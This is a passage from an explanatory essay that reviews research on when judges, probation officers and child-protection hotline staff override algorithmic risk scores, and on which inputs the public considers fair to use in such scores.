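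The weight that judges gave to probation and parole rose after a frightening case and then fell back. A model of their average habits would miss most of this change, so the estimate of 0.7 points covers only the steady part of their beliefs about inputs. Some of the remaining harm may come from beliefs that change from week to week, as Dawes's argument would predict.

### Whether accuracy is the right test

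All these comparisons assume that judges are trying to prevent misconduct. A judge might predict perfectly and still release a risky defendant because he is raising two children alone. Her decisions would then lead to a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm's, even though she made no mistake about risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

Angelova and colleagues reply that bail judges in this city may not lawfully pursue other aims, because the law allows them to consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. They also looked for signs that judges had other aims. Judges who cared mainly about violence might do badly on missed court dates but well on violent arrests, but the researchers did not find this pattern. Judges who cared about racial equality might accept more misconduct in exchange for smaller racial disparities. But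 more accurate judges also tended to have smaller disparities between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. When the researchers split defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

These tests make some alternative aims unlikely, but they do not directly test the case of the single father. A judge who favours parents over other defendants of the same age, race and education would look like a poor predictor in every test. Angelova and colleagues accept that if judges have aims the law doesn't permit, the study shows only that the judges fall short of their legal duty, not that they predict badly. They also limit their argument to decisions with a single lawful aim. In sentencing, judges may also consider punishment and deterrence, so a higher reoffending rate would not by itself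 show that an override was wrong.

### Overrides in probation and corrections

Probation officers use scores to decide how closely to supervise people. The selective labels problem mostly disappears here, because these people live in the community and researchers can see who is rearrested. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) analysed 259,571 people under US federal supervision. Officers scored each person on 15 inputs, and the total placed the person in one of four risk levels. Officers could override the level with a supervisor's approval.

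They did so in 10.6 percent of cases, nearly always to raise the level. This is partly because about a third of people started in the lowest level and could only move up. The type of offence also made a very large difference. The last column of the table is calculated from Cohen and colleagues' figures.

| Offence | Share of everyone supervised | Share of all overrides | Chance of an override |
|---|---|---|---|
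| Sexual | 3.1% | 26.3% | about 90% |
| Violent | 7.3% | 16.0% | about 23% |
| Weapons | 14.8% | 9.9% | about 7% |
| Drugs | 43.8% | 23.0% | about 6% |

Studies in Canada found a similar pattern. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) examined overrides of the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, a widely used risk instrument. According to Cohen and colleagues' review, officers overrode the risk level for 35 percent of people convicted of sexual crimes and 15 percent of others. Overall, they raised it for 14.9 percent of people and lowered it for 1.6 percent. A smaller study of young offenders by Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found override rates of 74 percent for those with sexual offences and 42 percent for the rest, and every override raised the risk level.

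Overrides do not always raise the risk level, though. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied 3,646 people assessed with the same inventory. Staff overrode the risk level for only 237 of them, and lowered it for 144 of those.

Researchers usually measure the effect on accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose 1,000 people are at a low level, where 10 percent reoffend, and 1,000 are at a high level, where 40 percent do. The AUC is 0.70. If officers move 200 people from the low level to the high one, and those people still reoffend at 10 percent, the AUC falls to 0.66, because a larger share of the people at the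 high level won't reoffend.

In the federal system, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016) found that people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others at their original risk level. In the larger 2020 study, Cohen and colleagues again found that the levels predicted rearrest less well after overrides than before. Accuracy also fell in the studies by Wormith and colleagues and by Schmidt and colleagues. In Guay and Parent's study, it fell among the people whose levels staff changed. The exception is McCafferty's (2015) study of about 11,000 young people in Ohio, where the fall was not statistically significant.

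Some of these officers were probably double counting. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent and colleagues, 2022) examines a version of the inventory for young people. Its abstract reports that upward overrides were associated with criminal history, peer relations, personality and attitudes, all of which the instrument already scores.

The sexual offence overrides are harder to interpret. If officers thought these people were more likely to be rearrested for any crime than their scores suggested, the evidence is against that belief. In Cohen and colleagues' data, 13.6 percent of people who received an override under the sexual offence policy were rearrested within two years, compared with 18.9 percent of everyone supervised. Their lower scores may explain most of that difference, but there is no sign of the extra risk that an upward override implies.

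Officers may instead have been worried about new sexual offences, which a score for general rearrest isn't designed to predict. Schmidt and colleagues found that, for young offenders, overrides also made the risk levels worse at predicting sexual reoffending. Or officers may have accepted that the risk was low but thought that even a small risk of a sexual offence justified close supervision. That would be a judgement about how much harm matters, so a lower AUC doesn't show that it was wrong.

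Many of the officers may not have held any of these beliefs, because federal policy lists sexual offences as grounds for an override, and overrides under that policy made up 45 percent of the total. The discretionary overrides are better evidence of what officers thought. The people who received them also had lower scores than average, and 15 percent of them were rearrested. But closer supervision may also have prevented some offences. If it did, an override would be counted in these studies as a mistake even when the officer had correctly judged someone dangerous and the added supervision had prevented an offence.

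## The view that overrides correct for what the model leaves out

The warning about broken legs depends on their being rare. In the earlier example, only 10 cases in 1,000 contained one, so the judge's wrong overrides far outnumbered her correct ones. Suppose instead that 500 of the 1,000 cases contain a decisive fact that the model lacks. If the judge still spots nine in ten of these facts and still imagines one in a tenth of the other cases, she will correctly override 450 scores and wrongly override 50. With these error rates, her correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones when more than one case in ten contains such a fact.

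Staff at child protection hotlines probably work under conditions like these. They take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families an investigator should visit. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a model used in Colorado that relies mainly on a household's past contact with child protection. The current allegation is not an input, so staff who have just heard it always have important information that the model lacks. A family with no history tends to have a low score even if the caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A family with a long history will probably have a high score even if the caller describes nothing that the state counts as abuse or neglect.

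An input can also be wrong. If a court's database lists four missed dates for a defendant who missed none, the invented pretrial score will be 16 points too high, and a judge who knows about the error should depart from it. In both situations, the decision-maker overrides the score because of a belief about what the model has taken into account, and the override improves the decision if that belief is true.

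If overrides correct for what the model leaves out, decision-makers should override wrong scores more often than right ones. The people whose scores they override should also have different outcomes from others with the same score.

### Wrong scores at a hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its hotline staff the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. One model estimates each child's chance of being removed from home, and another estimates the chance of being reported again. Staff see one score from 1 to 20, the highest that either model gives any child in the family. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool also flags the case, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

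The county later discovered a software fault. Some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the model could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. The county disclosed the fault, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) compared the scores staff had seen with the scores they should have seen. Most errors were small, and only 10 percent of cases were off by more than 5 points.

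Ordinary records can't show whether an override corrected a mistake, because nobody knows which scores were mistaken. Here the researchers had both the correct score and the wrong one that staff saw. Suppose two families both have a correct score of 15, but staff see a 9 for the second. Staff who rely only on the displayed score will investigate the second family less often, but staff who also use the call and the family's records may investigate both about equally often. Researchers could not ethically have shown staff false scores on purpose, so the fault served as a natural experiment.

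Fogliato and colleagues analysed 10,946 reports from when the tool was in use and 12,680 earlier ones. They compared cases with the same correct score, controlling for the month, staff member and type of allegation. The table converts their estimates into more familiar terms. The middle column shows how often staff would investigate if they investigated half of comparable cases with correct scores. The last column shows, for investigated families only, the odds that the agency then offered services or reopened an old case, relative to comparable families with correct scores.

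| Error | Chance of investigation (50% with a correct score) | Odds of services or a reopened case |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 63% | 2.8 times as high |
| Score too low, and a flag missing | 58% | 3.1 times as high |
| Score too high | 54% | 1.2 times as high |
| Score too high, and a flag shown wrongly | 71% | 0.3 times as high |

When the fault made a score too low, staff investigated more often than they did for correctly scored families. They seem to have been right to do so, since those investigations led to services more often. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) had already reported that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

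In the last row, where the tool wrongly flagged a family, staff seem to have investigated more often, and the investigations less often led to anything. This may be automation bias, or following a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. But the row covers only 41 cases, and neither estimate passed the researchers' own test for statistical significance. Staff may also have followed the flag to avoid an extra step under a rule about supervisors, rather than because they believed the score.

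### Correcting a score or ignoring it

In the first row of the table, staff investigated families with understated scores more often than families with correct ones. If staff had only been correcting for the fault, they would have investigated both groups about equally often, so the groups probably differed in other ways. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the errors from facts about the families, which confirmed that the fault was not random. Their comparison is good evidence that staff didn't follow the scores blindly, but it can't show how much of each error staff corrected.

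It also can't show that staff noticed anything wrong with the scores. A screener who ignored every score and decided from the call alone would pass this test, because faulty scores couldn't mislead her. She would also override correct scores whenever her own judgment differed from them.

Staff took some account of the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 77 percent of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 65 percent, and 49 percent of the rest, down from 61 percent. But the main analysis found that, apart from the flag's effect, decisions were linked to the correct score about as strongly after staff could see scores as before. The link did seem to grow stronger among high scores. For families with lower scores, many apparent corrections may just have been staff deciding as they had before.

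Surprisingly, when cases warranted a flag, staff investigated them equally often whether or not the fault had hidden the flag. Fogliato and colleagues point out that staff still saw fairly high scores for most of these families. They also suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general. If so, the tool can affect decisions even when the exact score doesn't, which makes reliance on it harder to measure.

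It probably helped that hotline staff could still look up the correct records, even when the model had received zeros, and that many had learned to read those records before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people who started the job afterwards would do as well. Someone who has only seen the summary may not realize that a family with a score of 6 has a long file.

People in other settings have corrected errors more selectively. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Bushway and colleagues (2012) of sentencing in Maryland, where officials had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but they gave more lenient sentences when an error made the recommendation for a violent offence too low. If the judges were correcting mistakes, they mainly corrected those that made recommendations too high.

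### What hotline staff believe about the inputs

Two interview studies from 2022 examined what staff in Allegheny County believed about the tool. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues found that how much workers relied on the tool depended on what they knew about a family beyond the model's data and what they believed the tool could and couldn't do. Staff tried to work out which inputs had driven a score, and they used these guesses to judge it too high or too low.

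Such guesses can lead to good corrections. Suppose a screener believes that the score rises with every past report about a family, and sees that one hostile neighbour made most of them. If she's right about how past reports affect the score, she has good reason to think it's too high. But the experiment on social media feeds described earlier gives some reason to doubt that people can learn a model's inputs by watching its output, especially when there are hundreds of them. A screener who wrongly thinks that the tool ignores past reports will double count them, and will feel just as sure that she is correcting an omission.

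Cheng and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, combined interviews with four years of decisions from the same hotline. They estimated that the investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points if the algorithm alone had decided. The actual difference, with staff deciding, was 9 points. Workers attributed the smaller difference to considering the family's whole situation and adjusting for the algorithm's limitations.

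Fogliato and colleagues found a similar pattern. With the tool in use, staff investigated 62 percent of cases involving Black children and 53 percent of others, a gap of 9 points. If the county had investigated only the families with the highest scores, the rates would have been 66 and 51 percent. But the gap had also been 9 points before the tool existed. Staff responded to changes in the score in much the same way for Black children as for others, so they narrowed the gap by continuing to give weight to other things, not by overriding more high scores for Black families. A smaller gap may be desirable, but it doesn't by itself show that staff picked the right families.

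### The randomized trial in Colorado

Children's later outcomes make it easier to judge whether the right families received a visit. Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial covering 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and agree on which families to investigate. Each child had a score from 1 to 20 that reflected the chance of removal to foster care within two years, but the teams could see the scores for only about half of the households, chosen at random.

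The workers knew what the score predicted and which kinds of information it used, but nobody explained why a particular child's score was high or low. Trainers had also gone through examples with them in which following the score alone would be a mistake. The teams could already look up nearly all the model's information themselves. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the score summarized a family's history and did not measure every kind of risk.

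Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the child protection agency had no part in producing. Their main measure averages six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergencies. Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score (*p* = 0.046). Admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13, though this result was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.068). The share of children in the worst 1 percent for harm fell from 1.5 percent in the control group to about 0.6 percent.

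These results are encouraging but tentative. The researchers preregistered the six kinds of visit, but not the way they combined them or the analysis of the worst 1 percent. Other ways of combining the visits also pointed to less harm, though the evidence was weakest for a simple count of relevant visits (*p* = 0.100).

By the usual measures, the teams hardly relied on the score. They investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without it, and access to it did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. If the trial had recorded only how closely decisions followed the score, we might have concluded that the tool had no effect.

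Grimon and Mills tested whether the teams had become better at choosing whom to investigate by looking at the children they decided not to investigate. Random assignment had made the treatment and control groups similar at the start, and the teams left about the same share of each group uninvestigated, so less harm among these children in the treatment group would mean the teams had become better at recognizing who was safe. Harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, although the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Investigators also found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited in the treatment group, compared with 6 percent in the control group.

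The teams' choices improved without shifting towards the children with the highest scores, so the teams must have been using information that the score didn't contain. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers were considering which families a visit would help, while the model predicted only which children were at high risk. For example, 30 percent of the children with the highest possible score had already been through an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

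### What the teams discussed

Grimon and Mills also searched the teams' written notes. Teams with access to the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (*p* = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (*p* = 0.039). The researchers take this as a sign that the score drew attention to information that complemented it. Once the score had summarized the family's history, workers could spend more effort on what had changed and how serious the new allegation was.

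That explanation fits the custody result better than the explanation about time. The researchers' list of time words includes "past", "previous" and the team's abbreviation for "history", and the risk model already uses a family's history. Some of the extra mentions could come from workers discussing the reasons for a high score, which might encourage double counting. The differences in the notes were also small. When Grimon and Mills trained a classifier to predict from the topics in the notes whether a team had access to the score, its AUC was about 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

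Better support comes from the kinds of cases in which the tool helped. Almost all the reduction in harm was in more complicated reports, such as those whose notes expressed uncertainty, those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss, and those about children with a recent hospital visit. The estimated effect for other reports was close to zero. Saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's history would plausibly help most in complicated cases. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any score at all reminded workers to think about family history.

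The evidence on disparities is weaker. Without the tool, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families suffered more harm than others, and Black children probably did too. The estimated gaps were 50 to 80 percent smaller with the tool, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to their own error in using a statistical command.

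They also found that, without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were comparable. That would be a very large effect, but the sample had only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with access to the score probably did better than the score would have done alone. The estimate is indirect because the law did not allow a trial in which the algorithm made the decisions. Angelova and colleagues found the reverse for most bail judges, but those judges usually decided in a few minutes from a report built around the score's own inputs. The teams had a new allegation that the model had never seen, and several people to discuss it with.

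We don't know how much the workers' accurate beliefs about the inputs contributed. Grimon and Mills think clarity about the inputs helped, but all the teams had it. Finding out would require comparing the workers with people who see the same predictions without knowing what went into them.

### Do people know when they know more?

In the second of three experiments in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025), Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied whether people adjust an algorithm's predictions more when they have useful private information. Participants predicted demand for products and could see the algorithm's predictions.

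In the first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and gave the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they had valuable information it lacked. The researchers call this naïve advice weighting, and it increased prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

The invented pretrial score shows why a constant weight causes trouble. Suppose two 30-year-olds have each missed four court dates, so both have a score of 36. The first is the defendant from the earlier example whose hospital records explain the missed dates, and the judge correctly estimates his risk at 20. For the second, she has no private information. She also puts his risk at 20, but only because she thinks that missed dates don't matter much, and in his case the model is right. If her weight of advice is always 0.6, she will end at 29.6 for both:

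20 + 0.6 × (36 − 20) = 29.6

For the first defendant, she stays 9.6 points too close to the score. For the second, she moves 6.4 points too far from it and releases someone whose true risk is above the cutoff. No constant weight would be right for both defendants, because the best weight is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

This experiment is evidence against the view that overrides are corrections. If they were, people would depart from the prediction mainly when they had something to add. Instead, the participants gave too little weight to good information when they had it, and too much weight to their own opinions when they had nothing new. The size of an adjustment was therefore a poor guide to whether the person had anything to add.

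In the second experiment, the researchers told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it weighted them. Participants became better at judging when and how to depart from its predictions, and their error fell by 25 percent. This supports a more modest version of the view, that people can use private information well, but only if they know the model lacks it. A judge with the hospital records can't tell whether to adjust a score unless she knows whether the model already accounts for the hospital stay.

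The third experiment encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of private information. This reduced error by 34 percent. A judge who follows that rule starts with the score of 36 rather than her own estimate, and adjusts it only for information that the model leaves out. For the defendant with the hospital records, she subtracts the 16 points that come from the missed dates and reaches 20. For the other defendant, she has nothing to adjust for and stays at 36.

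A rule that allows overrides only for factors the model leaves out would stop decision-makers from acting on most of the beliefs that could make a score look wrong. A judge could not lower a young defendant's score because she thinks the model overweights youth. Dawes and Meehl would presumably have approved, because the rule keeps the human contribution they accepted and excludes the reweighting they thought people did badly. It would also have ruled out many of the probation overrides that Parent and colleagues linked to criminal history and attitudes, which the instrument had already scored.

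Knowing a model's inputs isn't always enough to use its prediction well. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment knew that the AI used only the X-ray, yet they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. The experiment had no comparison group without this knowledge, so the radiologists might have done even worse without it. Their task was also harder than that of a forecaster who can check her information against a list of features. Two readings of the same X-ray can overlap to any degree, and knowing that the AI used the X-ray doesn't help much in estimating the overlap.

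People who follow the rule can still go wrong when deciding how large an adjustment to make. In the hospital example, the judge can read the answer off the points table, but a hotline worker who hears a disturbing allegation has no such table. As with missed dates that a score ignores, she should adjust only for how much more or less worrying the call is than usual for families with similar histories. She is right that the allegation isn't one of the model's inputs, but if she treats every alarming call as a reason to raise the score, she will raise nearly all of them.

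## Which inputs people think a risk score should use

Many people think that some inputs to risk models are unacceptable. A judge may object to a score that is high because a defendant is young, or because his friends have criminal records, even if she has no information the model lacks. A rule that allows overrides only for such information wouldn't let her override the score because of that objection. Researchers have asked the public, and some professionals, which inputs they would allow and why.

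### Ten inputs of a recidivism tool

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied opinions about COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to predict reoffending. It relies on a long questionnaire that covers topics from parole violations to school grades. In autumn 2017 the researchers surveyed 576 Americans, 196 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 380 through a survey firm whose sample roughly matched the census. Respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide whom to release on bail. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether it was fair to use each of ten inputs.

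The table shows the answers of the Mechanical Turk respondents. The remainder in each row were neutral.

| Input | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
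| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

The census-matched sample ranked the inputs similarly, but its respondents agreed less about each one. Missed court dates would probably rank near the top, since they are part of a defendant's own record. Age's rank is harder to guess because the researchers didn't ask about it. They didn't ask about race or gender either, so the objections to half of these inputs are not simply objections to using a legally protected trait.

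### Why people call an input fair

Drawing on law, philosophy and social science, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed eight properties of an input that might explain these judgements. The same respondents rated each input on all eight, again on seven-point scales. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how each rating related to the odds of calling an input fair.

| Property | What respondents rated | Change in the odds of "fair" per extra point |
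|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The information is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| Causes the outcome | It can cause a defendant to breach bail | × 1.29 |
| Reliability | Someone can assess it reliably | × 1.27 |
| Volition | A person can change it by choice | × 1.18 |
| Privacy | The information is private | × 0.95 |
| Vicious cycle | Using it can cause a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |
| Disparity | Using it can harm legally protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
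| Group membership | Belonging to a protected group can cause it | × 1.03 (not significant) |

Suppose a respondent is equally likely to call an input fair or unfair. Rating its relevance one point higher would raise the chance that she calls it fair from 50 to 71 percent, while rating its volition one point higher would raise that chance only to 54 percent. Moving from one end of the volition scale to the other would have only a slightly larger effect than one extra point of relevance.

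The researchers also tested whether they could predict a person's fairness judgement from her eight ratings. They fitted a formula to half of the data and tested it on the other half, counting neutral answers as "fair". It was right for 88 percent of the Mechanical Turk judgements and 87 percent of the others. Always guessing "fair" would have been right for 57 percent of the Mechanical Turk judgements, and guessing the majority view of each input would have been right for about 72 percent (both calculated from the published figures). Most of the formula's errors were on answers near the middle of the scale. It was wrong for about a third of the "neutral" and "slightly unfair" answers but only 1 percent of the most favourable ones.

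The same formula predicted most respondents' judgements, so Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people reason in much the same way and disagree mainly about which properties an input has. Respondents disagreed most about causes, such as whether living in a dangerous neighbourhood can lead someone to breach bail. The formula's predictions differed between respondents on roughly the same inputs as their real answers did, even though it weighs the properties identically for everyone.

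If this is right, many beliefs that sound normative are partly predictive. Someone who says that school grades shouldn't count may only doubt that grades are related to breaching bail, and outcome data might change her mind. But the evidence depends heavily on the question about relevance, and "relevant to the decision" can mean either that an input predicts the outcome or that it ought to count. A respondent who took it in the second sense was answering the fairness question twice, so her fairness judgement would be easy to predict from her answer about relevance. The researchers found that people gave similar ratings when they weren't asked about fairness. That makes it less likely that respondents adjusted their ratings to fit their fairness answers, but it doesn't show what they meant by "relevant".

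### More than a correlation

One way to separate the two meanings is to tell people that an input is predictive and see whether they still object. Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate*, did this in a nationally representative survey of 1,095 US adults. Respondents rated 16 types of data in each of two scenarios, one in which a car insurer wanted to predict who would file claims and one in which a lender wanted to predict who would fail to repay on time. Kiviat told them that, according to the companies' statistical analysis, every type helped predict the outcome.

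They still objected to many of them. About three quarters thought it fair for insurers to use accident history, and about as many thought it unfair for them to use grocery purchases. The same information could be acceptable for one purpose and not for another:

- 75 percent thought it fair for car insurers to use speeding tickets, but only 33 percent thought it fair for lenders.
- 68 percent thought it fair for lenders to use credit reports or scores, but only 36 percent thought it fair for car insurers.

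Some inputs were also unpopular even though they measured behaviour people had chosen. Web browsing, social media activity and grocery shopping ranked near the bottom with race and sex, while smoking and speeding tickets ranked considerably higher. This is consistent with the COMPAS survey, where volition had a small effect.

Kiviat asked respondents to explain some of their ratings. Those who called an input fair mostly said that it was related to the outcome, but they seldom cited the statistics. They preferred explanations that made sense to them, for example that someone who pays other bills late will probably repay a loan late. Others appealed to character, arguing that a person who is responsible with credit is likely to be a responsible driver. Some respondents who called an input unfair refused to believe the correlation existed, so telling people that an input is predictive doesn't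 always convince them that it is.

The most common complaint, though, was that an input grouped people who deserved different treatment. Some respondents pointed out that people move house because of an eviction or a better job. Respondents were also wary of data on driving late at night because, as one put it, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." They objected much less to data on hard braking and sharp turns, although insurers would collect both kinds of driving data from the same device in the car. Half of respondents thought it fair to use data on how someone drives, compared with about 30 percent for when or where someone drives.

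Kiviat had found similar objections among US policymakers in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), a study of the debate over credit scores in car insurance. Policymakers wanted an acceptable explanation of why credit scores predict claims, and didn't want insurers to treat unlucky people as if they had been irresponsible. Insurers responded by presenting the scores as a sign of personal responsibility. According to a summary of the study on The Society Pages, a sociology website, policymakers also sought exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child. These exceptions are much like overrides written into the rules in advance.

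An objection of this kind can be about risk, blame or both. Suppose that 20 percent of people who pay their bills late go on to default on a loan. If those who were careless default 30 percent of the time and those who fell ill default 10 percent of the time, a lender who treats them alike makes a predictive mistake, and knowing about an illness is useful private information. If both groups default 20 percent of the time, the score is equally accurate for both, and the objection is purely moral. Kiviat's respondents knew only that late payment predicts default on average, so we can't tell from their answers which situation they had in mind. The judge who learns that a defendant missed four court dates while in hospital may likewise consider the defendant less risky, less to blame, or both.

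### Race and gender

Leaving out an input can also make a score less accurate. Suppose that 20 percent of the defendants with a score of 36 are women, and that the true risk is 28 percent for the women and 38 percent for the men. The score is right on average, since 0.2 × 28 + 0.8 × 38 = 36, but it is 8 points too high for the women. If the cutoff for recommending detention is 35, the model recommends detaining these women. If it used gender, it would recommend releasing them.

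In a survey of 100 people by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2016), 21 percent thought it fair for a pretrial tool to use race and 26 percent thought it fair to use gender. Those shares rose to 42 and 55 percent when people were asked to consider a case in which the input made predictions more accurate. The survey was small and not an experiment, but it suggests that accuracy matters to many people and that most still want race left out even when it improves accuracy.

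Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, studied a different drawback of blind tools, harm to the groups people might expect them to protect. They asked a representative sample of 1,009 US adults to choose between a pretrial tool that ignored race (or gender) and one that used it. Among people who received no further information, 90 percent preferred the race-blind tool and 65 percent the gender-blind one.

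Other participants first read a short argument attributed to some experts. The argument about race was that police often arrest Black men for minor violations while letting white men go, so three prior arrests are a weaker sign of danger for a Black defendant, and a tool that ignores race will overestimate his risk. The argument about gender was that women are less likely to commit violent crimes. After reading the argument, participants on average no longer clearly preferred a tool that ignored race or gender. The change was about as large in separate surveys of 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers.

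A third group saw how many defendants each tool would release, and support for using race or gender rose with the share of Black or female defendants who would be released. Participants who learned that the tool using race would release fewer Black defendants gave almost the same answers as people who had no information. Nyarko and colleagues infer that people already expect the use of race to make things worse for Black defendants. If so, much of the opposition to using race depends on a belief that it would raise Black defendants' scores, which could be false for a particular model.

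The experiment does not isolate the effect of accuracy, because the experts argued that a blind tool is both inaccurate and harmful. Many of those who chose the tool that used race explained that it would predict better, and hardly any mentioned that it would release more Black defendants. Support for using race was also higher after participants read the argument than after they saw any of the release figures, which came without information about accuracy. Accuracy may explain part of this difference, although the researchers suspect that the argument's examples were simply easier to relate to. Participants also read only one side of the debate. Nyarko and colleagues report that Harrison and colleagues (2020) found that people generally preferred an algorithm that ignored race, even when it led to unequal accuracy or unequal chances of bail.

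The main surveys date from 2017, 2019 and 2020, and opinions may have changed since then. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, still uses the COMPAS survey as evidence of how people judge inputs. It also reports that views of automated decisions depend heavily on the domain and the type of decision, which fits Kiviat's results.

### Family data in child welfare models

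Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed eight social workers or social work students and four parents for about 90 minutes each. The participants explored an algorithm's predictions for synthetic cases modelled on data from Allegheny County. The researchers asked them whether a fair algorithm should take five facts into account.

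Half of the interviewees wanted the algorithm to exclude the family's race, the child's gender and the alleged abuser's gender. Only 2 of the 12 wanted it to exclude the child's age. Those who would use age mostly said it helps predict risk, because a very young child can't tell anyone what is happening. Interviewees who worried about racial bias disagreed about whether the algorithm should use race. One parent thought that using it would leave room for systemic racism, while a social worker wanted the algorithm to use a family's race to counteract bias. Some interviewees would have allowed any factor that research had shown to be linked to maltreatment.

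When they compared pairs of cases, however, at least 10 of the 12 wanted the algorithm to treat two families alike if they differed only in race. That includes at least four of the six who would let it use race. These views can be consistent, because someone who says a model should "use" an input may not mean that the input should raise or lower anyone's score. One interviewee, for example, wanted the algorithm to use race only for reporting disparities.

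The interviewees agreed most about the allegation itself. When two cases differed in the type of allegation and the alleged abuser's age, all 12 gave priority to the more serious allegation. The Colorado model leaves out the allegation, so hotline staff there have a normative reason as well as a predictive one to look beyond the score. The interviewees disagreed more about how to use the child's age in specific cases than about whether it should matter in principle. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six gave priority to the younger child and five wanted equal treatment.

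Only 12 people were interviewed, so these counts don't show what social workers or parents in general think. The parents also came from the researchers' social media contacts and from parent groups, and families who have been through an investigation might answer differently. The interviewees did have cases to consider, whereas respondents in the COMPAS survey rated inputs without seeing a defendant or a score. They could call school grades unfair without knowing whether grades moved the score by 1 point or 15, or how many more offences might occur if the model ignored grades. A judge who overrides a score because an input seems unfair has to release or detain a particular person, and may have to answer for what that person does next.

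## The view that overrides express what ought to count

A judge can fully agree with a risk score and still refuse to act on it because she also cares about deterrence or retribution. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this as the omitted payoff problem. On this view, it explains many overrides that look like errors.

A judge can override the invented pretrial score without disagreeing about the risk. Suppose she thinks that jailing a defendant before trial does 35 units of harm, and that the misconduct it would prevent does 100. Jail is then worthwhile if the risk is at least 35 percent, which is the court's cutoff. But she also thinks it is worse to jail someone whose youth accounts for much of the risk, because he can't control his age, and she puts that harm at 49 units. Her cutoff for defendants under 23 is therefore 49 percent. If a 22-year-old with three missed court dates has a score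 of 47, she believes the score but releases him. She would detain him if a fourth missed date raised his score to 51.

If a decision-maker accepts a model's forecast but overrides it because she thinks an input shouldn't count, a more accurate model wouldn't change her mind. This attitude seems common, since many of the people Kiviat surveyed objected to inputs even though she had told them the inputs were predictive.

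### Why youth raises risk and lowers blame

Age is the clearest example because the same facts about young people support both a higher score and a lighter punishment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) points out that young people tend to be more impulsive, less averse to risk and more easily influenced by their friends. These traits make them more likely to commit crimes but also less blameworthy, at least under US law. The Supreme Court ruled out the death penalty for offenders under 18 in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) and mandatory life sentences without parole in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012). Several states also have more lenient rules for adult offenders under 21 or 25.

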